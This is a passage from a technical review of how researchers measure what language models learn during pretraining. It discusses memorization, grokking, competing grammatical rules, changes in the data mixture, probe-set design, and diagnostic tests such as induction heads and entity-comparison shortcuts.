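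The gap between the losses on seen and unseen examples can also appear partway through training. *Memory Dial* (2026) describes a training method with an adjustable pressure to memorize. Increasing the pressure lowered the final loss on seen examples from 2.41 to 1.74, while the loss on unseen examples stayed near 2.56. There was almost no gap for roughly the first 40% of training. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) reports that, in models that generate text by gradually filling in masked characters, the training and validation losses fell together until the models began to copy training text. The validation loss then rose suddenly.

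### Memorization and delayed generalization

Some passages occur many times even in a single pass over the training data, because the web is full of copies. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) studied passages that the finished Pythia models had memorized, meaning that a model given the first 32 tokens produced the next 32 exactly. The study compared two sets of 32 memorized passages, one with more than five copies in the training data and one with at most five, against control passages with similar numbers of copies.

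In the 1-billion-parameter model, the loss on the heavily copied passages separated from the controls by step 256, and the loss on the rare ones by step 1,000. Both are within the first 1% of training. For the rare passages, this is probably too early for memorization to be the cause. If five copies are scattered at random through 143,000 steps, the chance that at least one appears in the first 1,000 is about 3%. Unless the data contain many near-copies, the rare passages were probably easier to predict than the controls before the model had trained on them. Memorization could explain the result for the heavily copied passages, because a passage with thousands of copies could well have appeared by step 256.

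Seen and unseen text can therefore differ in difficulty as well as exposure. *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models* (2025) avoids this problem with its definition of counterfactual memorization. A model has counterfactually memorized a string at some point in training if its loss on the string is lower than that of a model trained in the same way without the string. Both losses are measured on the same text, so its difficulty cancels out, but the comparison requires a second training run.

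Eichin and colleagues also explain why some passages need many copies. They simulated a training update at each checkpoint and measured how closely its direction matched the one that lowers the loss on a passage. From step 256 on, updates from other text tended to point away from that direction for heavily copied passages, so the model needed repeated exposure to keep them. For the rare passages, the effect of other text was close to zero on average.

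A model may first do well on examples close to its training text and only later on others. Researchers call this grokking when the delay is long. In *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026) trained models of 35, 60 and 130 million parameters on web text for 2,000 steps and tested them on BLiMP's sentence pairs. For each pair, they searched the training text for the phrase that contains the grammatical contrast, such as "this sketch" versus "this sketches".

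In the 60-million-parameter models, pairs whose phrases occurred in the training text reached 80% accuracy 100 to 900 steps before the rest. This held for five kinds of contrast, while the training loss fell smoothly. Random splits of the same sizes did not produce this lag. But phrases that occur on the web probably contain more common words, which could make them easier even for a model not trained on them. A pair also counted as exposed if its phrase appeared at any point in the 2,000 steps, perhaps after the model had learned the contrast. The team also dropped a sixth eligible contrast because it showed no lag. The finding is plausible, but I would not yet use the lag to measure the effect of exposure.

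*Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* reports a similar delay in a full-scale run, using ten evenly spaced checkpoints of OLMoE. It counts a training sample as memorized once the loss on it is low and stays close to its final value. Benchmark scores improved later, and improvement on mathematics and code required many more memorized samples than improvement on commonsense questions. However, the paper acknowledges that in a nearly single-pass run, the loss on a sample can settle before the model trains on it, so samples counted as memorized may just be predictable. Muckatira and colleagues also object that the benchmark scores come from checkpoints that had been fine-tuned, so pretraining alone may not explain the delay.

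### Two rules that fit the same text

Held-out text cannot show some changes in a model, such as a change in the rule it uses to form English questions. To turn "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move" into a question, an English speaker moves the main clause's auxiliary verb to the front to get "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?" A simpler rule moves the first auxiliary in the sentence and produces "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?" For many sentences, including "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait", both rules give the same question. A model trained only on such questions has no direct evidence about which rule is right.

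In *Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers*, Murty, Sharma and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers on 100,000 examples of this kind, with ten seeds at each of five depths. They measured ordinary validation accuracy on 1,000 held-out examples and generalization on 10,000 sentences on which the rules disagree. At the best depth, validation accuracy levelled off early, while generalization kept improving long afterwards. The same happened when models had to change a verb's tense or close nested brackets.

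Earlier studies stopped training when validation accuracy levelled off, and some concluded that ordinary transformers don't learn the syntactic rule. In Murty and colleagues' experiments, average generalization accuracy at that point was below 40% for questions and below 50% for tense. With longer training, it reached about 80% on datasets where the earlier studies had reported less than 20%. Very shallow and very deep models rarely generalized.

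A bigger held-out set would not have helped. Suppose that two settings of the weights, *w* and *w*′, give the same predictions for every context that can occur under *q*. Then

*L*(*w*, *q*) = *L*(*w*′, *q*),

whatever the two models do elsewhere. A statistic that looks inside the model can do better on matched text. On training examples, Murty and colleagues measured how closely a model's computation resembled a tree, and the score was highest at the depth that generalized best. It rose during training at every depth, though, so it could not have dated the change in behaviour.

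In *Sometimes I am a Tree*, Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024) trained models with 50 seeds on several versions of the question data. Every model reached 100% on the in-distribution test, but accuracy on sentences where the rules disagree ranged from 0% to 100%. A score of 0% is as informative as 100%, because it means the model applied the word-order rule every time. Some runs settled on one rule, while others swung between high and low accuracy on these sentences throughout training, which a flat validation curve would not show.

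The swings were measured as the average absolute change in accuracy between consecutive checkpoints, which were saved every 2,000 steps. Runs with small swings ended at either 0% or 100% accuracy. A single seed, or a single checkpoint from an unstable run, would have been misleading.

The training mixture influenced which rule the models learned. Besides forming questions, the models had to copy some statements, which could include sentences where a clause separates the subject from its verb. Without such sentences, the models trained from all 50 seeds failed to learn the syntactic rule for questions. The result also depended on how many distinct sentence structures the statements contained. With fewer than five, the models memorized the structures, with 5 to 20 they tended to be unstable, and with at least 50 they settled on the syntactic rule.

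These models had a vocabulary of 72 words, so one may doubt how far the results carry over to real language models. Later work has extended the design in several directions:

- *Bearing Syntactic Fruit with Stack-Augmented Neural Networks* (2025) applies the same kind of test to German questions as well as English ones.
- *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) removed individual attention heads from small models. This hardly changed in-distribution accuracy but tended to lower accuracy out of distribution, so matched text would have given little sign of what those heads did.
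- *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) trained models on data in which certain tokens always played certain roles, then reversed the roles. Models with a vocabulary of 100 tokens failed the reversed test, while models with a larger vocabulary passed.

*Once a Tree, Always a Tree?* (Yamaguchi, Taniguchi and colleagues, 2026) used more natural text, Wikipedia filtered to remove evidence of whether a verb agrees with its subject or with the nearest noun. Models the size of GPT-2 small trained first on 50 million tokens of one language, with or without this evidence, and then on 50 million tokens of filtered English. On English test sentences where the two rules disagree, having seen the evidence in the first stage raised accuracy from 56.0% to 61.5% when the first language was English, by 1.7 points when it was German, and by 0.5 points when it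 was Japanese. Chance is 50%, so even the best models were far from consistently making verbs agree with their subjects.

Sentences that distinguish the two rules are rare in natural pretraining data but do occur, so a switch between rules should lower the held-out loss slightly, by the *p* × *d* of the earlier formula, with a very small *p*. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* found that models with up to 70 billion parameters switch between behaviours, which suggests that the problem also occurs outside toy grammars.

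### When the mixture changes during training

Many developers now change the mixture partway through a run. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues, 2025) describes two stages. The first used at least 90% of the training computation and drew more than 95% of its text from the web. The second used selected web pages, academic papers, instructions and synthetic mathematics. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes three stages, each with its own mixture: up to 5.9 trillion tokens of general pretraining, then 100 billion tokens chosen for mathematics, code and question answering, and finally 50 or 100 billion tokens to extend the length of text the model can handle.

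At such a boundary, the training loss can jump even if the weights hardly change. If the mixture switches from *q*₁ to *q*₂ between steps *t* and *t* + 1, the jump is

*L*(*w*ₜ₊₁, *q*₂) − *L*(*w*ₜ, *q*₁) = [*L*(*w*ₜ₊₁, *q*₂) − *L*(*w*ₜ, *q*₂)] + [*L*(*w*ₜ, *q*₂) − *L*(*w*ₜ, *q*₁)].

The first bracket measures the change in the model on the new text. The second measures the difference between the two mixtures for a fixed model. Evaluating the last checkpoint of the first stage on held-out text from both mixtures gives the second bracket.

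A fixed probe set removes the second bracket, so any jump on it reflects a real change in the weights. But that change could come from the new mixture or from the learning rate, which usually changes at the same time. If the probe set matched the first mixture, the loss on some of its sources may rise because the model no longer trains on them. In OLMo 2, the learning rate fell linearly to zero during the second stage, and *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) also describes reducing it to zero while giving more weight to high-quality sources. While the learning rate is high, each update overshoots a little, which keeps the loss above the level the model could otherwise reach. As the rate falls, the overshoot shrinks and the loss can drop on nearly all text, even if the model has learned no new skill.

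The cleanest control is to branch the run at the boundary and vary the two factors separately:

| | Learning rate held constant | Learning rate reduced to zero |
|---|---|---|
| **First mixture** | Ordinary further training | Effect of the decay alone |
| **Second mixture** | Effect of the new text alone | The developers' actual recipe |

If a jump appears in both runs with a falling learning rate and in neither of the others, the decay caused it. If it appears in both runs with the second mixture and in neither of the others, the new text caused it. A jump that appears only in the run with both changes requires both. All four runs should start from the same weights and the same optimizer state (the running averages that the training algorithm uses to scale its updates), because resetting the optimizer can itself cause a disturbance.

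*From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) shows that outsiders can do this with a released model. It restarted the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 from the end of its first training stage, at step 1,907,359, with the saved optimizer state. It then trained the model with the published recipe on another 50 billion tokens, about 1% of what the model had already processed.

Even without new training runs, one can compare losses on different data sources. OLMo 2's first mixture had 83 billion tokens of source code, but the published list for its second mixture includes no general code collection. If the loss on ordinary code still falls after the switch, learning-rate decay is a more likely cause than further training on code. The final checkpoint needs separate treatment because it does not come from a single run. Walsh and colleagues ran the second stage of the 7-billion-parameter model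 three times with different data orders and averaged the resulting weights.

Another difficulty appears in *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition*, in which Shirin Abkenar, Fu and colleagues (2026) compared how word forms and word meanings develop in Pythia and the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3. For word forms, they wrote 32 test items, such as "I love" followed by "books." or "book.", and tracked the probabilities of the right and wrong endings. For meanings, they measured how similar a word's internal representation at each checkpoint was to its representation at the final one.

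| | Word forms level off | Representations level off | Length of the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 1–10 billion tokens | After 100 billion | 300 billion |
| OLMo 3, first stage | 10–100 billion tokens | About 2 trillion | 5.9 trillion |

The second statistic, similarity to the final checkpoint, is weak evidence for the team's conclusion that models acquire word forms before meanings, though the conclusion may be right. This similarity has to reach its maximum at the end of the run, whatever the model learns. In both models it levelled off about a third of the way through, although OLMo 3 had by then processed some 20 times as many tokens as the other model. The timing may therefore depend more on the length of the run than on the learning of meanings.

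The main OLMo 3 curves stop at the end of the first stage, so they don't show the effects of the later mixtures, although the team lists checkpoints from all three stages. Extending the representation curve across a stage boundary would require choosing a reference checkpoint. For the first stage, its own last checkpoint is a better reference than the finished model, because similarity to the finished model would mix the effects of the first stage with those of text from later stages.

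### Estimating the loss on a different mixture

If a researcher has kept the loss on each example, a new mixture does not always require a new evaluation. Let ℓᵢ be the loss on example *i*, drawn from the mixture *q*. The loss on another mixture *q*′ is approximately

*L̂*(*q*′) = Σ *v*ᵢℓᵢ / Σ *v*ᵢ, with *v*ᵢ = *q*′(*x*ᵢ) / *q*(*x*ᵢ).

Each example counts more if it is more common in the new mixture. When only the shares of the sources change, *v*ᵢ is the source's new share divided by its old share. The price is extra noise, which the effective sample size summarizes:

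*N*_eff = (Σ *v*ᵢ)² / Σ *v*ᵢ².

This is roughly the number of equally weighted examples that would give the same precision. Take a probe set of 1,000 passages of equal length, mostly from the web, and a target mixture with much more mathematics:

| Source | Passages | Loss | Old share | New share | Weight *v* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web | 900 | 3.0 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| Code | 80 | 1.5 | 0.08 | 0.20 | 2.5 |
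| Mathematics | 20 | 2.5 | 0.02 | 0.30 | 15 |

The average loss is 2.87 on the old mixture and 2.55 on the new one. The weights add up to 1,000 and their squares to about 5,278, so the effective sample size is 1,000,000 / 5,278, or about 189. Most of the drop in precision comes from the 20 mathematical passages, which represent 30% of the new mixture. If the researcher expects to reweight, it is better to collect a similar number of passages from every source at the start.

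The formula has two limits that matter for checkpoints. First, it assumes that the distribution of text within each source stays the same. OLMo 2's second mixture kept only web pages that passed a stricter quality filter, so changing the share of web text in the first mixture would not reproduce the second. Second, reweighting cannot add text that the probe set lacks, such as the sentences that distinguish two grammatical rules if they have probability zero under *q*.

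Averages over examples, such as losses and accuracies, can be reweighted to match a new mixture. A learning coefficient has to be estimated again, because changing the loss also changes which nearby weights are most likely to be sampled.

### Probe text that leaks into training

A probe set can also change category during a run. If a training batch contains a copy of an out-of-distribution item, the item becomes seen text, and a jump in the curve may mark the point where the model trained on the copy. Developers sometimes add related text on purpose. OLMo 2's second-stage mixture includes the training questions of GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems. The GSM8K test questions were out-of-distribution for most of the run, apart from any stray copies on the web, but in the second stage they became held-out text from one of the mixture's sources. An improvement on them at that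 point would not be good evidence that the model had become better at reasoning in general.

The direct way to check whether probe text appears in the training data is to search for it. Muckatira and colleagues could rule out copies of whole BLiMP sentences because a program generated the sentences and they were released after the training text was collected. An exact search misses paraphrases and translations, and the training data for many models are not public.

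Another approach is to use the model's probabilities to guess whether a text was in its training data. *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* uses one such method, Min-K%++, to remove suspect benchmark items. The early separation that Eichin and colleagues found is a reason for caution, because a text that is easy to predict can be mistaken for one the model was trained on. Filtering may then remove the easiest items and make a skill appear to emerge later. Where the order of the training data is public, a researcher can instead find the step at which each copy appeared and check whether the jumps coincide with those steps.

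### Arguments for matched and mismatched data

Matched data don't require a guess about which skill to look for, and they weight each change by how much it matters for the training task, so a transition on a matched set is unlikely to be trivial. They also suit geometric measures better, because training lowers the loss on the mixture, and a checkpoint may be far from a minimum of the loss on other text.

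Probe data that doesn't match the pretraining mixture can distinguish between rules that fit the mixture equally well, as the question experiments show. Such data also makes models easier to compare. Pythia and OLMo were trained on different collections, so matching the probe data to each model's mixture would require different text for each, and a difference between their curves could come from the text rather than the models. Michaelov and colleagues avoided this by using the same sentences for all their models.

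The objection to mismatched data is that researchers have unlimited text to choose from. A researcher who tries 20 unusual probe sets may find a jump in one of them by luck, or a real change that matters for nothing else. A model can also fail on unusual text for a simple reason. In a grammar test by Shirin Abkenar and colleagues, several Pythia models continued "This book is" with "my" rather than "mine". The team attributes this to how common "is my" is in the training text, so the result may reflect word frequency instead of grammar.

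This objection is much weaker when the researcher names two competing rules in advance and builds a probe set on which they give opposite answers. A high or low score then suggests which rule the model is following, and a score near chance may mean it is following neither. For an open-ended search through a training run, held-out text from the mixture, stored by source, is a better starting point.

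## How are diagnostic datasets for known skills built, and what have they shown?

A diagnostic dataset is a probe set that someone has built to test one named skill. It contains little else, so nearly all of its tokens are relevant. In return, the researcher has to design items on which only that skill leads to a high score, which is difficult. There are four main constructions:

| Construction | Example item | What the researcher records |
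|---|---|---|
| Minimal pair | "She betrayed the woman" / "She greeted the woman" | Which sentence is more probable, or whether a linear probe can tell them apart |
| Repeated random sequence | 50 random tokens, then the same 50 again | The loss on the second copy, and where attention heads look |
| Templated prompt | "run → running, write →" | Whether the model continues with "writing" |
| Counterbalanced item | "Between France and Brazil, which country is larger?", asked in both orders | The answer in each order |

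The two sentences in a minimal pair, such as a grammatical and an ungrammatical sentence in BLiMP, share almost all their words, so anything that makes the whole sentence easy or hard affects both about equally. Templated prompts are useful because a program can generate many of them with known answers. Counterbalanced items are used when a model could get the right answer for the wrong reason.

### Repeated random tokens

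In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) followed 34 transformers through training with two measurements. One, the in-context learning score, is the loss at the 500th token of ordinary text minus the loss at the 50th, averaged over many passages. Hoogland and colleagues later adopted this score.

A model that uses a long context well predicts the 500th token better than the 50th, so its score is negative. A score of −0.4 nats means the model typically gives the 500th token about 1.5 times the probability it gives the 50th.

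The other measurement uses a sequence of random tokens followed by an exact repeat, so grammar, facts and common phrases don't help the model predict them. If the tokens are drawn uniformly from a vocabulary of 50,000, no model can average a loss below 10.8 nats on the first copy. The loss on the second copy can fall almost to zero, but only if the model uses the first copy to predict it. Researchers therefore know the best and worst sensible scores before training starts, which is rare for a language test.

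Olsson and colleagues use such sequences to define an induction head. When the current token has occurred before, the head must attend to the token that followed it last time (prefix matching) and increase that token's probability (copying).

Between about 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, models with more than one layer abruptly formed induction heads, and the gap between the two losses jumped from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4. One-layer models showed neither change. The team then altered the architecture so that each head could combine information about the current and previous tokens, which makes induction possible in a single layer. With this change, one-layer models also improved, and deeper models improved earlier. Removing the induction heads from small attention-only models eliminated almost all of their in-context learning. For large models, the evidence is only correlational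 and comes from about 15 checkpoints per run.

After the jump, the score stayed near 0.4 nats for the rest of training, but Olsson and colleagues warn that the mechanisms may still have been changing. The loss at the 50th token kept falling, so the loss at the 500th must have fallen equally fast to keep the difference constant, and the model may have needed new mechanisms to achieve that.

A repeated random sequence also contains only cases in which copying is correct, so it can show that copying improves predictions but not that it makes them worse. In the opening paragraph of a Harry Potter novel, the models became better at completing "Dursleys", which had appeared earlier, and worse at predicting "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" until then.

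### How the items shape the curve

A jump on a diagnostic dataset may come partly from the dataset. Suppose that a model becomes steadily better at a skill, that *m*(*t*) is its level at step *t*, and that it can solve an item once this level exceeds the item's difficulty. Its accuracy is then

*A*(*t*) = *g* + (*c* − *g*) · *F*(*m*(*t*)),

where *F*(*m*) is the fraction of items with difficulty below *m*, *g* is the score from guessing (the floor), and *c* is the highest score the model can reach on the test (the ceiling). Say the level rises by one unit every 1,000 steps. If all the difficulties lie between 2 and 3, accuracy climbs from floor to ceiling in 1,000 steps. If they are spread evenly between 2 and 8, the climb takes 6,000 steps. The model learns equally steadily in both cases.

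Real difficulties don't form a single scale, and models sometimes get worse, but the formula is useful for thinking about thresholds. Researchers often date a skill to the first checkpoint at which accuracy passes some fixed value *A**. The model passes it when the solvable fraction of items reaches

*F* = (*A** − *g*) / (*c* − *g*).

The lower the ceiling, the more of its final improvement the model must have made before the skill counts as present.

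This matters for Reblitz-Richardson's four sets of sentence pairs, each of which has its own onset date. Pairs in the moral and sentiment sets differ by a single word. In the syntax set, one sentence of each pair has a local error, such as "handed finished the report" for "handed the finished report". In the compositional set, the moral sense depends on several words together. For example, replacing "protect" with "humiliate" in "She lied to her parents to protect her younger brother today" makes the lie worse.

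Reblitz-Richardson describes the curves for the single-word moral and sentiment pairs as steps, which rise from chance to their plateau within one interval of 1,000 training steps. The curves for the compositional and syntactic pairs rose over roughly 3,000 to 5,000 steps. The proposed explanation is that a model can learn single-word distinctions from local word statistics but has to combine information from several words to learn the others.

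The contrast is weaker than this description suggests. Mean accuracy on the single-word moral pairs rose from 58.6% at step 0 to between 73% and 76% at step 1,000 (two tables give slightly different values) and 94.2% at step 4,000. Less than half of this rise came in the first 1,000 steps.

The accuracy ceiling also affects the measured onset, which was the first checkpoint at which mean accuracy across layers reached 70%. Accuracy levelled off at about 96% on the moral set and about 77% on the compositional set. With a floor of 50%, the 70% threshold falls at 43% of the eventual rise for the moral set and 74% for the compositional set. Some of the 4,000 steps between the two onsets therefore reflects the lower ceiling rather than later learning.

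A second analysis of the compositional pairs supports this. The pairs are of four kinds, depending on whether the motive, the target, the consequence or a person's role changes the moral sense. Reblitz-Richardson trained the linear probe on three kinds and tested it on the fourth, which shares almost none of its contrasting words with the others. Accuracy rose from 55% at step 0 to 67% at step 2,000, almost half of its eventual gain, then reached 78% at step 5,000 and levelled off near 82% by about step 9,000. It passed 70% by step 3,000, which is 2,000 steps earlier than the original onset for the same sentences.

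This analysis also gives better evidence that the model represents more than individual words. A classifier that uses only which words occur, not their order or context, reached 86% accuracy on the single-word moral pairs, 80% on sentiment, 63% on the compositional pairs and 59% on syntax. The onsets came in the same sequence, so they may mostly reflect how well individual words predict the labels. At the end of pretraining, however, the linear probe transferred to the unseen kind of pair with 84.8% accuracy, compared with 59.8% for the word-only classifier.

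### Does the order of emergence agree across models?

The order in which a model learns several skills might be more reliable than the date it learns any one of them, since that date depends so much on the items and the threshold. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* tests this with 53 simple tasks and 38 composite tasks, most of them in templated prompts. For example, one simple task is to change "run" to "running", another is to capitalize letters, and their composite is to change "run" to "RUNNING". Other tasks include translating single words, finding a fact in a short passage, arithmetic and logic.

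The models have between 410 million and 13 billion parameters and come from the OLMo 2, OLMo 3, LLM360 and Pythia families. The team took about 20 checkpoints from each model's first trillion training tokens (Pythia models were trained on only 300 billion in total). They counted a task as having emerged at the first checkpoint where the model gave exactly the right answer on more than 80% of items.

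Copying emerged first, followed by simple string operations and questions about who a pronoun refers to. Changes of word form and translation came next, and the harder arithmetic and composite tasks emerged late or never. Across 45 pairs of models, the rank correlation between the orders of emergence averaged 0.81 and ranged from 0.64 to 0.93, where 1 means identical orders and 0 means no relation. The pretraining mixture seemed to matter little. The correlation was 0.87 between LLM360's Amber and Crystal, which both have 7 billion parameters, even though Amber's mixture is mostly natural language and Crystal's has much more code.

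The 0.81 figure may overstate how much the models agree about order, because the team put all the tasks that a model never learned in a single group at the end. If two models fail the same 50 of 100 tasks and learn the other 50 in unrelated orders, their rank correlation is still about 0.86, because they agree about which tasks are too hard. With 25 shared failures instead of 50, it is 0.57. The effect on the reported figure depends on how many tasks stayed below 80%. Composites that involve reversing a word mostly stayed at zero.

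The choice of threshold had a large effect:

| Definition of emergence | Mean correlation | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy above 50% | 0.86 | 0.60–0.96 |
| Accuracy above 80% at three checkpoints in a row | 0.79 | 0.60–0.96 |
| Half of the model's best score on the task | 0.53 | 0.09–0.87 |
| 80% of the model's best score on the task | 0.50 | 0.08–0.77 |

The team's explanation, which is plausible, is that a weak model can reach a fraction of its own poor best score without being able to do the task. The relative threshold may also lower the correlations by leaving almost no tasks in the unlearned group, because a model always reaches 80% of its own best score at some point. The lower correlations may therefore be closer to the agreement about order alone, although noise on low-scoring tasks would also reduce them. A fixed threshold makes tasks with low ceilings appear to be learned later,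 while a relative one can assign a learning time to a skill that the model never acquires.

The study was designed to compare the orders in which changes occurred, not to measure how sudden each one was. In the trillion-token runs, 20 checkpoints are about 50 billion tokens apart on average. The change that Olsson and colleagues observed took 2.5 billion tokens, so it would fit between two checkpoints.

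The composite tasks test a more specific prediction, that a composite skill emerges no earlier than its parts. This held in 54 of 76 cases. In 19 cases the composite emerged before one of its parts, and in 3 it emerged before both. All three involved giving a first letter, possibly because this is easier in the composite tasks. In the simple version, the model reads a phrase such as "the cat went up the tree" and has to answer "t", while in a composite it reads a single word. Some composite items also have a shortcut. For example, one task is to translate a word into Spanish and give the first letter, so the answer for "hello" is "h", from "hola". A model that knows no Spanish can get this right by copying the first letter of the English word.

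The team also tried to predict a task's learning curve without testing the checkpoints on it. For each task, they averaged the model's internal activations over prompts that it answered correctly. They predicted the curve of a held-out composite task from the curves of tasks with similar averages. The mean squared correlation between predicted and actual curves was 0.68 to 0.84, depending on the model. Any two curves that rise and level off are correlated, so the mean absolute error is more informative. It was between 7 and 20 percentage points, and it increased by 13.5 points on average when predictions used only simple tasks. A researcher could use such predictions to spot redundant tests, but not yet to replace testing.

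### Items on which shortcuts disagree

The first-letter example shows why a correct answer may not be evidence of the skill. Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026) designed their items with this problem in mind in *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*. They asked models to compare two countries, people, films, universities or US states, in questions such as "Between France and Brazil, which country is larger?"

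A model might answer with the name that occurs more often in its training text. In OLMo 2's corpus, France has about 212 million mentions and Brazil 67 million, so this rule gives the wrong answer. A model might instead always choose the first name or always the second. Asking each question in both orders separates all these strategies:

| Strategy | "France and Brazil" | "Brazil and France" |
|---|---|---|
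| More frequent name | France | France |
| First name | France | Brazil |
| Second name | Brazil | France |
| Larger country | Brazil | Brazil |

No two rows are the same, but with only one of the orders, each answer would always match two strategies. Counterbalancing also makes a position shortcut score exactly 50%, because always choosing the first name gives one right and one wrong answer per pair.

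Some pairs cannot separate frequency from knowledge, since larger countries tend to have more mentions (the correlation between the logarithms is 0.62). Chan and colleagues therefore fitted a logistic regression to each checkpoint's answers over all pairs:

*P*(choose the first name) = σ(*b* + *u* · log(*n*₁/*n*₂) + *v* · log(*a*₁/*a*₂)).

Here σ maps any number to a probability between 0 and 1, *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of mentions up to that checkpoint, and *a*₁ and *a*₂ are the true values, such as areas. The constant *b* captures a preference for one position. To see which strategy mattered most, the team removed each term in turn and measured how much worse the regression predicted the model's answers.

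They applied this to 26 checkpoints from each of four OLMo 2 models. On country area, all four began with the frequency shortcut and then moved to the position shortcut. The 1-billion and 7-billion-parameter models kept using the position shortcut. The 13-billion-parameter model switched to the correct method at about 1 trillion tokens, and the 32-billion-parameter model at about 400 billion tokens.

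Raw accuracy would have given a misleading account of this:

| Training tokens | 7B accuracy | 13B accuracy | 32B accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 billion | 66.8% | 66.7% | 56.4% |
| 101 billion | 50.8% | 57.3% | 61.3% |
| About 400 billion | 64.2% | 61.9% | 73.1% |
| About 1 trillion | 62.3% | 68.2% | 79.8% |
| Last checkpoint | 64.7% | 74.4% | 84.5% |

The 13B model did almost equally well at 9 billion and 1 trillion tokens, but it mainly followed frequency at the earlier checkpoint and used actual areas at the later one. According to the regression, the 7B model never used actual areas. Its accuracy alone might suggest that it learned the sizes of countries early and then forgot some of them, because its best score, 68.0%, came at just 17 billion tokens.

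A simpler analysis, without regression, sorts pairs by the model's answers in the two orders. At 84 billion tokens, the 32B model, when asked which of two people was born more recently, chose the second name in both orders for 72.5% of pairs. It was right both times for 19.5% and wrong both times for 7.9%. Its accuracy was about 56%, which mostly reflects its habit of choosing the second name, although the figure alone could be mistaken for a sign of weak knowledge or guessing.

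Chan and colleagues asked the 32B model to pick the larger and the smaller value in nine kinds of comparison, for 18 variants in all. The strategies appeared in largely the same order across variants, though some variants lacked some phases. At the model's earliest checkpoint, frequency was the dominant strategy in 15 variants, including eight of the nine that ask for the smaller value. Frequency usually gives the wrong answer when the model is asked for the smaller value, so the early preference is unlikely to be partial knowledge.

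To test whether the training data cause these phases, Chan and colleagues trained 163-million-parameter models on about a billion tokens of natural text with added sentences that state correct comparisons. The frequency phase peaked at step 200 regardless of the amount added. With 0.01% added or none, the models kept using the position shortcut. With 0.1%, the correct method emerged at around step 2,500, and with 1% it emerged within 1,000 steps, with no position phase. The frequency phase was much weaker when they selected natural text that mentions all countries about equally often. In a separate run, they left a fifth of the country pairs out of the added sentences, and the model learned to compare those pairs too, so it had not simply memorized the answers.

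These experiments are good evidence that word frequencies drive the early phase in small models. The evidence for OLMo 2 is only observational, with one run per size. The switching points are also approximate. The 13B checkpoints around the switch are 300 billion tokens apart, and accuracy had already reached 71.7% at 504 billion tokens before falling to 62.1% at 697 billion.

### Ambiguous words and rewording

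Chan and colleagues changed the order of the names to find out which rule a model followed. Changing the wording can also show how narrow the mechanism behind a score is. Rivière and Trott (2025), in *Start Making Sense(s)*, studied how Pythia models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters handle words with several meanings. One of their sentence pairs is "She liked the marinated lamb" and "She liked the friendly lamb", where "lamb" means food in the first sentence and an animal in the second.

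The study used 504 sentence pairs in which a shared word, such as "lamb", appears twice, and people had rated how related its two meanings are on a scale from 1 to 5. For each checkpoint, the study measured the distance between the model's two representations of the word and calculated *R*², the share of the variance in the human ratings that these distances explain. Because *R*² doesn't depend on counting right and wrong answers, it can show gradual improvement.

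*R*² rose sharply at steps 1,000 and 2,000 (about 2.1 and 4.2 billion tokens). The 14-million-parameter model was close to its final score of 0.15 by step 2,000, 1.4% of the way through training. Larger models also improved sharply at these steps but kept improving for much longer. The 410-million-parameter model reached 0.52 and the best model 0.60, compared with 0.64 for human raters. The timing was consistent across nine training runs of the smallest model with different seeds, but the attention heads involved were in layer 3 in about half of the runs and in layer 4 in the others.

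Rivière and Trott then looked for heads that attend from "lamb" to the word that determines its meaning. In the smallest model, two heads in layer 3 began to do this at about the time *R*² rose. Disabling both heads at successive checkpoints lowered *R*² more than disabling two other heads in the same layer, so the first two contribute to the result.

In all the original sentences, however, the informative word comes directly before the noun, so a head that always attends to the previous token would look like a specialist in ambiguous words. When the team changed the phrase to "friendly sort of lamb", one of the two heads still attended to "friendly", but the other attended mostly to "of". When a verb determined the noun's meaning, as in "He polished the case" and "He filed the case", almost entirely different heads responded. The 410-million-parameter model had several heads that passed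 all these tests, which makes them better candidates for a general mechanism.

Given the results on the reworded sentences, it is more accurate to say that the small model began to use a modifier directly before a noun at step 2,000 than to say that it acquired disambiguation. A simpler test of word order supports this. Rivière and Trott compared the probability of phrases such as "wooden beam" with that of "beam wooden", and found sharp changes at steps 512, 1,000 and 2,000. Across checkpoints and seeds, the results of this test predicted *R*² much better than the training step did. Because the reworded sentences had no human ratings, Rivière and Trott could track only attention on them, not whether the model separated the meanings as well as before.

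The timing is also close to when Olsson and colleagues saw induction heads form. Both skills require a model to pass information from one token to the next, so a single change could affect both tests. Sharp rises on two diagnostic datasets at the same checkpoint may therefore reflect a single transition.

### Floors, ceilings and saturation

On the single-word moral pairs, a linear probe reached 58.6% accuracy with OLMo-2 1B's untrained weights, probably because different words have different activations even in a random network. Accuracy at step 0 is therefore a better baseline than the 50% expected by chance, and developers often publish the step 0 checkpoint.

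A model can pass a short true-or-false test by guessing. In *What do Language Models Learn and When?*, three logic tasks have 12 items each, so a model that guesses at random has a 1.9% chance of getting at least 10 right and passing the 80% threshold. If its guesses were independent at each of 20 checkpoints, it would have about a 32% chance of passing at least once. Requiring a pass at three consecutive checkpoints nearly eliminates this risk. The 50% threshold used in one of the paper's analyses doesn't rule out guessing on these tasks, because guessing scores 50% on average.

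A test saturates when further changes no longer affect a model's score. The single-word moral pairs saturated early because the linear probe soon classified nearly all of them correctly. A plateau at a lower score is harder to interpret. In the study of ambiguous words, the smallest model levelled off at 0.15, but bigger models scored far higher on the same items, so the limit came from the smallest model rather than the items. The compositional moral pairs levelled off at 77% in the only model tested on them. Reblitz-Richardson leaves open whether the model could do no better or whether averaging the activations over the whole sentence discards information about word combinations. Testing larger models on the same pairs would help distinguish these explanations.

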